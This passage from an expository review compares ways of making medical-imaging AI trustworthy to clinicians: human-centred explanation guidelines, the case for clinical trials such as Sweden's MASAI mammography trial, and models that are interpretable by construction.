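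Under **Guideline 1**, the company should specify the clinical situation, its constraints and requirements, and the end users. "Breast radiologists" would be too vague, because a radiologist reading screening mammograms looks through many images, most of them normal, to decide which women to call back, while a radiologist in the clinic that sees those women decides whether to take a biopsy. Experience matters too, since the trainees in Ketabi and colleagues' survey did not share the senior radiologists' regard for standard scoring systems.

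Under Guideline 2, developers should justify their choice of explanation and state how good the evidence is. Repeated studies with users would be ideal, but Chen and colleagues accept that developers cannot always get access to clinicians, so they set out four levels of evidence.

| Level | What the developers know about users | In the mammography example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | They have not investigated them | An engineer likes heat maps and adds one |
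| 1: one-way | They ask users once and do not return with their conclusions | A questionnaire asks radiologists which explanations they prefer |
| 2: public | They draw on vetted public knowledge, such as clinical guidelines, expert consensus or large studies of similar systems | The company adopts BI-RADS because radiologists already use it |
| 3: iterative | They exchange views with users throughout development | Radiologists try a sketch, a mock-up and a working version, and the company revises each one |

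Published knowledge ranks above a one-off survey because survey respondents cannot point out that the survey asks the wrong questions. The company therefore reaches Level 2 without interviewing anybody, which is perhaps too generous. BI-RADS is good evidence of how radiologists describe a mass to one another, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to software that uses the same words. When a radiologist reads "spiculated margin" in a colleague's report, she knows that someone with similar training looked at the image. When software uses the same term, she may wrongly credit it with the same skill.

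**Guideline 3** concerns how the model follows from the justification. The software could estimate the shape, margin and density of the mass and calculate the likelihood of cancer from those estimates. If it instead calculated the likelihood in some other way and printed BI-RADS terms beside it, the terms would not explain the number. Some systems in the review, including one for breast masses, took an approach between these two, predicting such features and the diagnosis together from a shared network. Chen and colleagues advise developers to keep the method as simple as possible, so that people can trace it back to the justification.

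**Guideline 4** concerns communication. Format, the type of interface and the chance to respond can all change how well people use the same information. The company might put the BI-RADS terms in radiologists' existing reporting software, in the order they usually dictate them. It might also let a radiologist change "spiculated" to "circumscribed" and see the score fall.

**Guideline 5** is the ordinary requirement that the company report how accurately the software performs by itself, on data that suit the clinical task. Without that figure, nobody could tell whether a radiologist using the software does better or worse than the software alone.

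**Guideline 6** covers two kinds of tests of the explanation. Tests of correctness check whether the software calls a margin spiculated when expert radiologists do, and whether the score depends on the margin in the way the explanation implies. Tests with users might examine whether radiologists understand the output and rely on it appropriately. Even a company with Level 3 evidence has to run these tests, because the radiologists will mostly have commented on mock-ups, and the finished software may fail in ways that the mock-ups did not.

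All this is easier because radiologists already agree on a vocabulary for suspicious masses. If the company turned instead to software that estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from a normal-looking mammogram, BI-RADS would have no words for what the network detects, because a radiologist would see nothing to describe. Chen and colleagues consider even Level 2 evidence difficult or impossible to obtain for tasks beyond current human understanding, such as predicting a patient's ethnicity from a chest X-ray.

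Radiologists also cannot easily judge whether such an explanation is plausible. If a heat map marks an ordinary-looking patch of tissue, the model may have detected an early sign of disease or a quirk of the scanner. The company would therefore have to test whether doctors who see the explanation make better choices about which women to send for extra scans. That requires years of follow-up, or a large archive of old mammograms from women whose later health is known.

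### What later guidance adds

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) also consulted users for *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, studying 30 neurosurgeons who worked with a prototype that graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour. They combined the results with earlier research to arrive at five criteria. An explanation should be understandable without technical knowledge, relevant to clinical reasoning, truthful and quick enough for the task, and its plausibility should help clinicians judge the quality of the AI's decision. The researchers advise developers to choose the form of explanation by showing clinicians sketches or prototypes.

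They add to INTRPRT a firm priority for truthfulness, their word for faithfulness. An unfaithful explanation that looks poor can lead clinicians to reject good advice, and one that looks convincing can lead them to accept bad advice. A developer who chooses explanations only for their plausibility could end up with the ones that mislead clinicians most effectively.

Jin and colleagues therefore want plausibility to be informative, meaning that an explanation should look reasonable when the AI is right and unreasonable when it is wrong. Developers can test whether it does. The team applied the criteria to 16 common heat-map methods on two tasks that use several types of scan for each patient. The heat maps were understandable but failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility, and the researchers do not recommend them for clinical use.

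INTRPRT is for developers who have already decided to make a model transparent. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline, also covers that decision. The original version for medical imaging, *FUTURE-AI* (2021), advised developers to discuss clinicians' wishes and requirements with them early in the design phase. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* notes that the guidelines recommend discussing the requirements before development, but do not insist that AI in healthcare be explainable. Clinicians could conclude from that discussion that they don't need an explanation.

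The 2025 version, published in the *BMJ*, covers healthcare AI in general. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, 117 experts from 50 countries contributed to it. They agreed on thirty best practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Separating these principles keeps explainability from being used as a term for every desirable property. For example, *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* notes that documenting where the data came from belongs under traceability, and comparing performance between groups of patients belongs under fairness.

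A 2026 framework by Savage and colleagues, in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, sets three requirements for explanations. The first, technical robustness, is the basis for the other two. An explanation has to identify meaningful features of the image and respond sensibly when the image or the model changes. Its meaning also has to be clear. A white patch is sufficient for a pneumonia score if the patch alone would preserve the score, and necessary if removing it would change the score. If each lung has a similar patch, either patch might be sufficient and neither necessary. A radiologist who saw only one of them highlighted could wrongly conclude that the network had not used the other.

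The explanation also has to match the task. A box or an outline suits a biopsy, because the doctor needs a location. A measurement suits a decision based on a threshold, such as how far the aorta has widened. Estimating a child's bone age depends on the whole image, so similar past cases may help more than a highlighted spot. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) sets a similar requirement, which it calls clinical relevance. If software rates breast density, its explanation should focus on the dense tissue.

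The remaining requirement is adaptation to users. Savage and colleagues build it on technical robustness, whereas Chen and colleagues start with the users. The two approaches are fairly close, because Savage and colleagues' framework concerns the qualities of an explanation and INTRPRT sets out when to do the work. Savage and colleagues also go beyond a good standard design, suggesting that the software could learn from each user's feedback and adjust the style, detail or timing of its explanations.

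The warning from Jin and colleagues applies here, since clinicians may reward whichever explanations they find most convincing. Savage and colleagues accept that somebody must keep checking reliability as the explanations change, and think that simple tasks such as measuring an aneurysm may not need personalisation. They assign developers to build the means of giving feedback, vendors to organise the data, and hospitals to handle local testing and monitoring, whereas INTRPRT addresses only designers.

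Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, start from accidents. They use a safety engineering method to map who controls what in a system and what feedback each party gets, then consider what would happen if someone omitted an action, performed it wrongly, mistimed it or stopped it too soon. They identified 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. The unsafe actions include failing to verify the diagnosis properly and disregarding the AI altogether, so the analysis covers both over-reliance and under-reliance.

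Their six guidelines call for clear explanations, accurate information about the system's status and confidence, further explanation on request, prompts for critical thinking, consistency between explanation methods and a light workload. Much of this overlaps with INTRPRT, but each guideline is linked to the hazards it should prevent, so developers can say what a feature is for and testers can check whether it works.

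The prototype that accompanies the guidelines also shows how hard it is to turn them into a useful display. It gives doctors a score for how closely different explanation methods agree, and a low score is meant to prompt a second look. On 40 test images of skin lesions, two heat-map methods had an average overlap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.01. Hagiwara and colleagues count anything up to 0.4 as low agreement, so the great majority of images would set off the warning, and doctors would probably learn to ignore it. Their own example of a case that deserves a second look scored 0.363, well above the average. They have not yet tested the interface with clinicians.

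### A co-design project in chest radiology

Researchers at Aston University in England have worked with Sandwell and West Birmingham Hospitals NHS Trust on an interface for chest imaging. They began with two systems they had already built, one that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays and one that diagnosed COVID-19 on CT scans. Both used standard post-hoc explanation methods: Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map from activity inside the network, and LIME, which alters parts of the image to estimate which ones matter. In *CHERIE*, an earlier paper from the project, Fouad, Hakobyan and colleagues observe that complicated visual explanations and poor interfaces keep such tools out of clinics.

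*Human-Centered User Interface Design for Explainable AI in Chest Radiology* (Fouad, Hakobyan et al., 2026) describes the whole design process. Radiologists and other clinicians took part in co-design, helping to shape the interface rather than only commenting on a finished one. This produced a list of fifteen preliminary features. The team then built prototypes, revised them and presented the result at a multidisciplinary workshop.

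Radiologists at the workshop wanted to see the original image and the AI's marked version side by side or through an adjustable overlay. They also wanted explanatory text in different versions for radiologists, other clinicians and patients. Participants agreed that highlighting confidence scores, in line with clinical reasoning, would improve trust and efficiency and make them more willing to use the software.

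A radiologist needs the bare image as well as the heat map, because the colour covers the tissue that she has to judge. An engineer might easily have shown only the heat map. The request for several versions of the text fits the affordance argument, since the same sentence would not explain the result equally well to a radiologist and a patient.

The project has two weaknesses as evidence for human-centred design, though. The team chose its explanation methods before the co-design began, so clinicians influenced how the heat maps looked but had much less say over whether to use them. The reported gains are also participants' opinions, not measurements of reliance.

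For *CheXplain* (2020), a system that helps physicians explore an AI's analysis of chest X-rays, researchers first surveyed 39 referring physicians and 38 radiologists about how radiologists explain their findings to the doctors who request the scans, and what those doctors would expect from an AI. They then showed three physicians from different specialties an AI's output with no explanation. Next, they showed them rough mock-ups made with pencil, paper and slides, and asked for criticism and new ideas. The researchers had not yet built the system, so the physicians could still change what it would explain.

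### Whether practice has changed since 2022

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviews 371 studies from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 200 appeared in 2024, so more than half came out after the INTRPRT guideline.

Evaluations with users appear to have become much more common, but the two reviews' figures are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues found evaluations with end users in only 3 of 68 studies (4%), and they excluded cases in which one or two specialists merely confirmed that an explanation looked right. In the later review, 193 of the 371 studies (52%) checked the explanations in some way, and 104 (28%) relied mainly on experts or users, through interviews, reader surveys or usability tests. The later review counted expert checks more broadly, and Fotopoulos reports that these typically measured only plausibility, by asking whether the explanations seemed reasonable.

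Only 10 studies relied on quantitative measures, and most of these assessed the quality of the predictions and not that of the explanations.

The order of work seems to have changed little. In 305 of the studies (82%), researchers used only post-hoc explanations, which they typically added once the model was complete. Very few researchers used the experts' criticism to revise the model. Fotopoulos doesn't count the studies with formative user research, so we can't make a direct comparison with the zero reported in 2022, but lists early involvement of clinicians among the field's needs.

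There are some signs that researchers are paying more attention to clinical use. Earlier studies often gave a general aim such as "to improve interpretability", while more recent ones tend to specify what the explanation is for, such as matching BI-RADS or letting a radiologist confirm where a lesion is. Integration into decision-support software rose from 11 of 171 studies (6.4%) in 2017–2023 to 34 of 200 (17%) in 2024. The review covers only radiological images of cancer, and Fotopoulos acknowledges that it may have missed work in computer science journals, where some research on interface design appears.

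### Objections

Clinicians are busy, and human-centred design takes up their time. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) points out that evaluation by experts is slow and expensive, because each application needs its own specialists. The results are also partly subjective, since experts with different experience may disagree about the same explanation. Automatic measures avoid the expense but cannot establish whether an explanation is clinically relevant.

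Chen and colleagues concede much of this, citing limited access to clinicians, ethical restrictions, the complexity of medical data and developers' lack of training in design. They offer the levels of evidence as a compromise, so a company that cannot recruit radiologists can still build on published guidelines and say so openly. Early research can also be fairly cheap, judging by *CheXplain*, which used three physicians and paper mock-ups at that stage. Tests of the finished system cost more, but a company that claims its explanations improve decisions ought to run those tests however it designed the explanations.

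The objection is more serious for the profession as a whole. If dozens of companies each want to consult radiologists, they may keep returning to the same few volunteers, who are probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

Users may also ask for things that do not help them. Wagner and Schlippe's participants still made many false diagnoses with the display they liked best. Supporters of human-centred design can reply that designers also watch users work, try out alternatives and keep the ones that help, rather than giving users whatever they request.

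INTRPRT supports that reply only in part. It requires a check that the explanation is correct, but for the tests with people it mentions trust, reliance, satisfaction, users' mental models of the system and acceptance without ranking them. A company could follow all six guidelines, report that radiologists trust the software and enjoy using it, and never measure whether they catch its mistakes. Jin and colleagues have a stricter requirement, that an explanation should look wrong when the AI is wrong, which would fit well into the sixth guideline.

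The claim that this process leads to better-placed trust also rests more on argument than on measurement. Chen and colleagues say that following the guideline makes a model more likely to be transparent to its users. Their review could not test this because none of the 68 studies reported formative user research, so there were no systems known to have been informed by it to compare with the others. They found that developers skipped this research or did not report it, but they did not show that the explanations were worse as a result.

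One study in the review counts slightly against the case for human-centred design. Its eight radiologists judged the AI accurately with the help of explanations, although the team that developed the explanations reported no formative user research. The study is too small to settle much, and consulting radiologists first might have led to better explanations, but it suggests that developers can sometimes design useful ones without consulting users first.

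Researchers could measure the effect of human-centred design by giving the same model to several teams, only some of which work with clinicians, and having each team design an explanation. They would then count how often radiologists using each version follow the model's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. Each condition would need several teams, because otherwise one talented designer could account for the whole difference. Trials of particular interface designs are easier to run, but they evaluate only the finished display and provide little evidence of whether consulting clinicians improved it.

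## The case for testing instead of explaining

Some philosophers, doctors and lawyers think that medical software usually doesn't need an explanation. They think it is enough for the software to perform well in the hands of the people who will use it. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), a paper in the philosophy of medicine, calls this view reliabilism and associates it with the philosopher Alex John London, among others. Reliabilists argue that AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, and that doctors already accept many interventions that nobody can fully explain.

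### Treatments that nobody could explain

Aspirin relieved patients' pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium has helped stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

Reliabilists also point to treatments that came with a good explanation and failed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting lung cancer and dying than in the control group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development never win approval, although researchers had reason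 to expect each of them to work.

Evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on systematic research, gives more weight to well-run trials than to reasoning about how a treatment works. Supporters of testing compare an AI's explanation to an account of how a drug works. In their view, an explanation may help to improve performance or justify trust, but it has little value in itself.

Radiologists' reasoning is not transparent either. A radiologist may recognise pneumonia on a chest X-ray within a second and work out her reasons while she dictates the report, and an equally qualified colleague might disagree with her. A hospital can measure a program's accuracy more easily than hers, by running it on thousands of old X-rays whose diagnoses are known. If the hospital then chose a program because its reasoning was easier to follow, even though it missed more disease than another,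 some patients' health would suffer.

### Why a marked region cannot vouch for a decision

The argument so far is that explanations are unnecessary. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam went further, calling current explanation methods a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients.

Suppose the heat map highlights the lower part of the woman's right lung. That region contains the white patch, but also ribs, the edge of the diaphragm, perhaps a wire from a heart monitor, and grain from the portable machine. The map doesn't show which of these raised the score. The radiologist sees a patch that could be pneumonia and naturally assumes that the network responded to it for the same reason she did. Nothing on the screen supports that assumption, which is the one most favourable to the software. The map might have looked the same if the network had responded to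 the wire, so a map in the right place doesn't establish that the 0.90 is sound.

A saliency map that highlights the edge of the film would at least make a radiologist doubt the score. Such maps help her only if the misleading features the network relies on are visibly separate from the disease, and only experiments can show how often they are.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations against seven criticisms, but they concede most of this one for medical images. They think it is much weaker for patient records, because a high glucose value, unlike a single pixel, has a clear meaning of its own.

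*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) makes a related criticism of post-hoc explanations. Many methods fit a second, simpler model to the original model's outputs and present the simpler model's reasoning as the explanation. The two models can't match perfectly, or they would be the same. The user is left with what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", a false impression that she knows how the software works. This description fits LIME, which builds such a simpler model. Grad-CAM doesn't build one, but its maps still don't show what the network found in the marked region.

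They also dispute the argument from responsibility. If the woman was given antibiotics but had heart failure, an investigator would want to know why the software had scored her X-ray at 0.90. A stored heat map over the right lung would suggest that the white patch had misled the network. If the network had actually responded to signs of the portable machine, the map would mislead the investigator, and the hospital might go on using the software for other patients X-rayed in bed.

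Finally, a strict legal requirement for explainability would limit developers to models that simple explanations can approximate well. Babic and colleagues think this would make little difference to predictions based on a few items in a patient's record, but could make image analysis, where complex models have the greatest advantage, less accurate.

They allow two exceptions. The first is research, where rough explanations may help generate hypotheses to test. The second is software that rations something scarce, such as dialysis machines. Here they want a model that is interpretable by construction, even if it is less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance.

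For most diagnostic software, Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators demand well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. Many doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them, and rely on the FDA and other experts to check the evidence. Babic and colleagues would also let users change the inputs and see how the output responds. This comes close to explaining the output, because a radiologist who hides the white patch and sees the score fall from 0.90 to 0.40 learns that the patch contributed to the score.

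### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a trial within Sweden's national breast screening programme, is probably the best example of the evidence reliabilists want. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. This takes a lot of work, and nearly all the women are healthy. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

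In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious calcifications (specks of calcium) and soft-tissue lesions, and gave each marked region its own score. The radiologists knew the overall score from the start, but first looked at the images with the marks turned off.

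The software gave no reasons. A radiologist who saw a score of 10 and a mark on the image of the left breast knew where to look and how concerned to be, but had to judge the finding herself. Radiologists were told to call back every woman in the highest 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the software put 490 in that category. The radiologists called back 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. They rejected the software's strongest warning 301 times without knowing why the software had given it. That analysis came too early to show whether they were right every time.

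Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts in the table come from ecancer's news report on the trial, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
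| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms. In an earlier analysis, they also did 44.3% fewer readings, mainly because most mammograms needed one reader instead of two.

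Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defined success as at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This meets the target but is too uncertain to show that AI reduces interval cancers, although the news report presented it as a reduction.

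The 80.5% should also be interpreted with care. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been much larger. Some would probably have come to light later, and finding these early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have harmed the women. Lång and colleagues raised this concern in the earlier analysis, which had found 60 in situ cancers (cancers that have not spread into surrounding tissue) in the AI group and 38 in the control group. Later screening rounds should help to tell these possibilities apart.

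Even with these reservations, the trial is far more informative than a test of accuracy on stored images, because it measured what happened to women when practising radiologists used the software in a working screening programme. But it cannot show that giving radiologists reasons for the software's output would have been useless, since no group received any. It also cannot separate the effects of the marks, the scores and sending most mammograms to a single reader.

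The trial also used automation bias in an unusual way. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists less inclined to call back women at low risk and more alert to cancer in women at high risk. Supporters of explanation want clinicians to question each output, whereas this trial deliberately relied on their tendency to be swayed and measured the result. The rate of false alarms did not rise, and the interval-cancer result limits how many additional cancers the low scores could have led radiologists to miss.

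### The case in front of the clinician

The obvious objection to relying on trials is that they describe groups, while a radiologist has to judge one patient. The Swedish results at least describe fairly specific groups. In the earlier analysis, about one in 14 women with a score of 10 had a cancer found at screening, compared with six of the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7. A radiologist who knows these figures understands the score much better than one who knows only the software's overall accuracy, but she still can't tell from them whether the woman whose mammogram she is reading has cancer.

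A reliabilist would answer that a heat map can't tell her either, and that she should look at the breast. This answer is convincing when the software points to something she can see and assess. It is less helpful when she has nothing to see, as with software that estimates future cancer risk from a normal-looking mammogram, and even less helpful when no clinician checks the result. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

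Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison with drugs. They argue that AI is more like an X-ray machine than like aspirin. Only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because hospitals want its users to know enough about how it works to control its failures. The X-ray comparison supports teaching radiologists when the software tends to fail, which a reliabilist would welcome. It gives less support to showing an explanation beside every score, since radiographers don't receive an account of the machine's physics with each image.

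### Trials age and cost money

The Swedish radiologists used version 1.7.0 of one company's software with one model of mammography machine. The full results appeared almost five years after the first woman entered the trial. Companies update software much faster than that, and hospitals replace scanners and serve changing populations. All 16 radiologists worked at one site, and most were experienced, so the results may not apply to a clinic with less experienced staff.

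Lång and colleagues are storing the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions of the software on them. That would show how a new version scores the images, but not how radiologists respond to its scores. Lång and colleagues also warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely too heavily on the software over time, in which case performance might decline even if the software stayed the same.

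Reliabilists would answer much of this by approving software for specified uses, as regulators approve drugs for specified conditions, and discouraging untested uses. Developers would look for the conditions under which accuracy falls, and hospitals would keep auditing after installation. Software tested only on standing patients would not be approved for the woman's bedside X-ray, however sensible its heat map looked. Cinà and colleagues think explanations could help with this monitoring. A radiologist who notices heat maps repeatedly marking pacemakers could report it before an audit found the problem.

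The objection about cost is harder to answer. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients, as Cinà and colleagues point out. Screening suits trials unusually well because it involves huge numbers of people and cancer registries record the outcomes. But the FDA's list of AI devices now grows by hundreds a year, and nobody will run a 100,000-person trial for each one.

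Studies of stored images are cheaper. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a study of 30,724 examinations from Norway's screening programme. The study estimated that using AI to choose which scans get a second reading could cut the reading volume by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. However, the radiologists had read those scans without AI triage, so the study could not show how triage would change their reading.

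Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices in the United States had reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. They argue that testing should replace explanation as a safeguard. A regulator who stopped asking for explanations without strengthening the testing requirements would have neither safeguard.

### Finding faults before the trial

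Explanations can also help the people who build the software. A developer who looks at heat maps for 500 X-rays and finds that half of them highlight the corner where one hospital prints its label has reason to suspect that the model is relying on the label, even though no single map could show that a diagnosis is correct. Cinà and colleagues argue that developers could discard implausible models in this way before spending money on a trial. Reliabilists can accept this use. Ghassemi and colleagues accepted that explanations can be useful across many cases, and Babic and colleagues make an exception for research that covers much of the same use.

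In a well-known example from patient records, researchers predicting death from pneumonia found that a neural network ranked people with asthma as being at lower risk than others. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate but readable model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. Reliabilists reply that the network's prediction was right for patients who receive standard care, that the mistake would lie in using it to decide who needs that care, and that a clear statement of what the software had been tested for would have prevented this. That is fair, but somebody has to realise that predicting risk under standard care differs from deciding who needs it, and seeing that the model treats asthma as lowering risk is a good way to find out.

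Chen and colleagues call the choice between validation and transparency "artificial", because a developer can provide both. Cinà and colleagues agree, and say that thorough evaluation should be the default, while the need for an explanation should depend on how the software is used. Software that sharpens images in the background might not need one, but software that predicts complications might, if clinicians are expected to assess its reasons. The remaining dispute is mostly about the explanation displayed beside an individual patient's result. Reliabilists would require it to pass the same kind of test as the software, with evidence that clinicians make better decisions when they see it.

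## The case for models that are interpretable by construction

Supporters of explanation and supporters of testing mostly argue about black boxes, but developers could instead build models that are interpretable by construction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the best-known argument for doing so whenever a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

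### Rudin's argument

Like Babic and colleagues, Rudin objects to post-hoc methods that explain a black box by imitating it with a simpler model. If the simpler model matched the black box's computation perfectly, developers could keep it and discard the original. If it matches only some of the time, some explanations are wrong. An explanatory model that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients is wrong about one in ten, and the doctor can't tell which patients those are.

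Even an explanatory model that gives the same answers as the model it explains may reach them differently. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. It might use age and criminal record but not race. Both of those factors are correlated with race in the data, so an explanatory model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone. A defendant would then hear, wrongly, that the software had used his race.

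Rudin illustrates how little heat maps explain with a photograph of a dog and two maps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so neither can explain why the network chose "Siberian husky".

The argument is strongest against explanations meant to represent the whole model. A partial explanation can still be true, such as that hiding the white patch in the woman's right lung lowers her pneumonia score.

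Rudin also points out that people often have information that the software lacks. Suppose the woman has a history of heart failure, and the network saw only her X-ray. Her doctor would want to lower the score, but can't tell whether it already accounts for an enlarged heart on the image, and so may count the same evidence twice. If the doctor could read the model, she could check.

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, having worked on applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding one that needed a black box. The best evidence for this comes from data with meaningful entries, such as a patient's age. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image analysis and that interpretability is harder to define there, but thinks developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy.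 Three designs test this claim.

### Comparing patches with learned examples

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a prototype network that identified birds. *IAIA-BL* (2021), by Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues including Rudin, adapted ProtoPNet to breast masses on mammograms. The adapted model first classifies the edge of the mass as circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated, then estimates the probability of cancer.

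1. A convolutional network converts the picture of the mass into a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell holds 512 numbers that describe one patch.
2. The model stores 11 prototypes, which are also lists of 512 numbers. Each comes from a patch of a real training image, so the software can display it. Four show circumscribed margins, three indistinct and four spiculated.
3. The model calculates the squared distance d between each prototype and each cell, and converts it into a similarity, log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 4 gives about 0.2.
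4. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities.
5. It multiplies the 11 averages by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each type of margin.
6. It combines the three margin scores into a probability of cancer:

total = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − 155) / 100))

The radiologist sees the patient's mass beside the training patches the model matched it to, with the similarities and weights. If the patches look nothing like the mass, she has a reason to reject the result. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues that this suits clinicians, who often judge by recalling typical cases. Ordinary software can also display similar past cases, but they may have played no part in its answer, whereas this model bases its answer on the comparison.

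She could check the last two steps with a calculator, but the first step is an ordinary deep network, and nobody can follow how it arrives at the 512 numbers.

### Naming the findings first

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that first estimates a set of named findings, called concepts, and then predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A hypothetical model for breast masses might estimate the probability that the margin is spiculated and the probability that the shape is irregular. It would multiply each probability by a weight, add the results to a fixed starting value called the bias, and use the logistic function to convert the sum into a probability of cancer.

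| | Model's estimates | After a radiologist's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Spiculated margin (weight 2.0) | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2 |
| Irregular shape (weight 1.0) | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7 |
| Bias | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Sum | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Probability of cancer | 0.73 | 0.35 |

The radiologist thinks that the lines around the mass are overlapping normal tissue, so she changes their value from 0.9 to 0.1, and the probability falls by about half. Changing an entry in a post-hoc list of findings would not affect the probability.

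Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, using a model that graded arthritis from 0 to 3. The X-rays were labelled for ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. To simulate a helpful radiologist, they replaced the model's estimates of these findings with the recorded ones. Replacing two of the ten reduced the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A real radiologist would sometimes make the wrong correction, and Koh and colleagues say that studies with people are needed to prove a benefit.

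The main knee model used a small neural network to turn findings into a grade, and such a network is harder to follow than a weighted sum. In the simulation, a version that used a weighted sum was about as accurate before any corrections, but the corrections improved it less. The researchers could not explain why.

### Mapping the tissue, then classifying the map

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that produces a readable picture as an intermediate step. The system analyses optical coherence tomography (OCT), a three-dimensional scan of the back of the eye. One network turns the scan into a map labelled with 15 classes, including normal anatomy, signs of disease and image artefacts. A second network uses only this map to suggest how urgently to refer the patient and to estimate the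 probability of each of several diseases.

An eye specialist can compare the first network's tissue map with the scan and check for errors, such as normal tissue labelled as fluid. De Fauw and colleagues trained several copies of that network, whose maps can differ where the scan is ambiguous, and the specialist can watch the alternatives as a video. The second network is still a black box, so she can't see how it got from the map to the referral.

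The design also made it easier to switch to another manufacturer's scanner. Because a map looks much the same whichever machine took the scan, the researchers only had to retrain the first network, and referral accuracy held up.

### Accuracy compared with black boxes

Barnett and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

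| Study | Task and measure | Readable design | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Type of margin, AUROC (higher is better) | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Barnett and colleagues | Cancer, AUROC (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Koh and colleagues | Arthritis grade, typical error (lower is better) | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| De Fauw and colleagues | Referral, error rate (lower is better) | 5.5% | 5.5% |

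The retinal comparison is the most reassuring, because it used 997 patients and the two best of eight human experts made errors in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases when they had only the scan. The mammography comparison tested cancer prediction on only 75 masses. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable model ran from 0.74 to 0.94, so the comparison can't show which model was better. Radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer scored 0.91. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,136 masses they collected, mainly because normal tissue obscured the margin.

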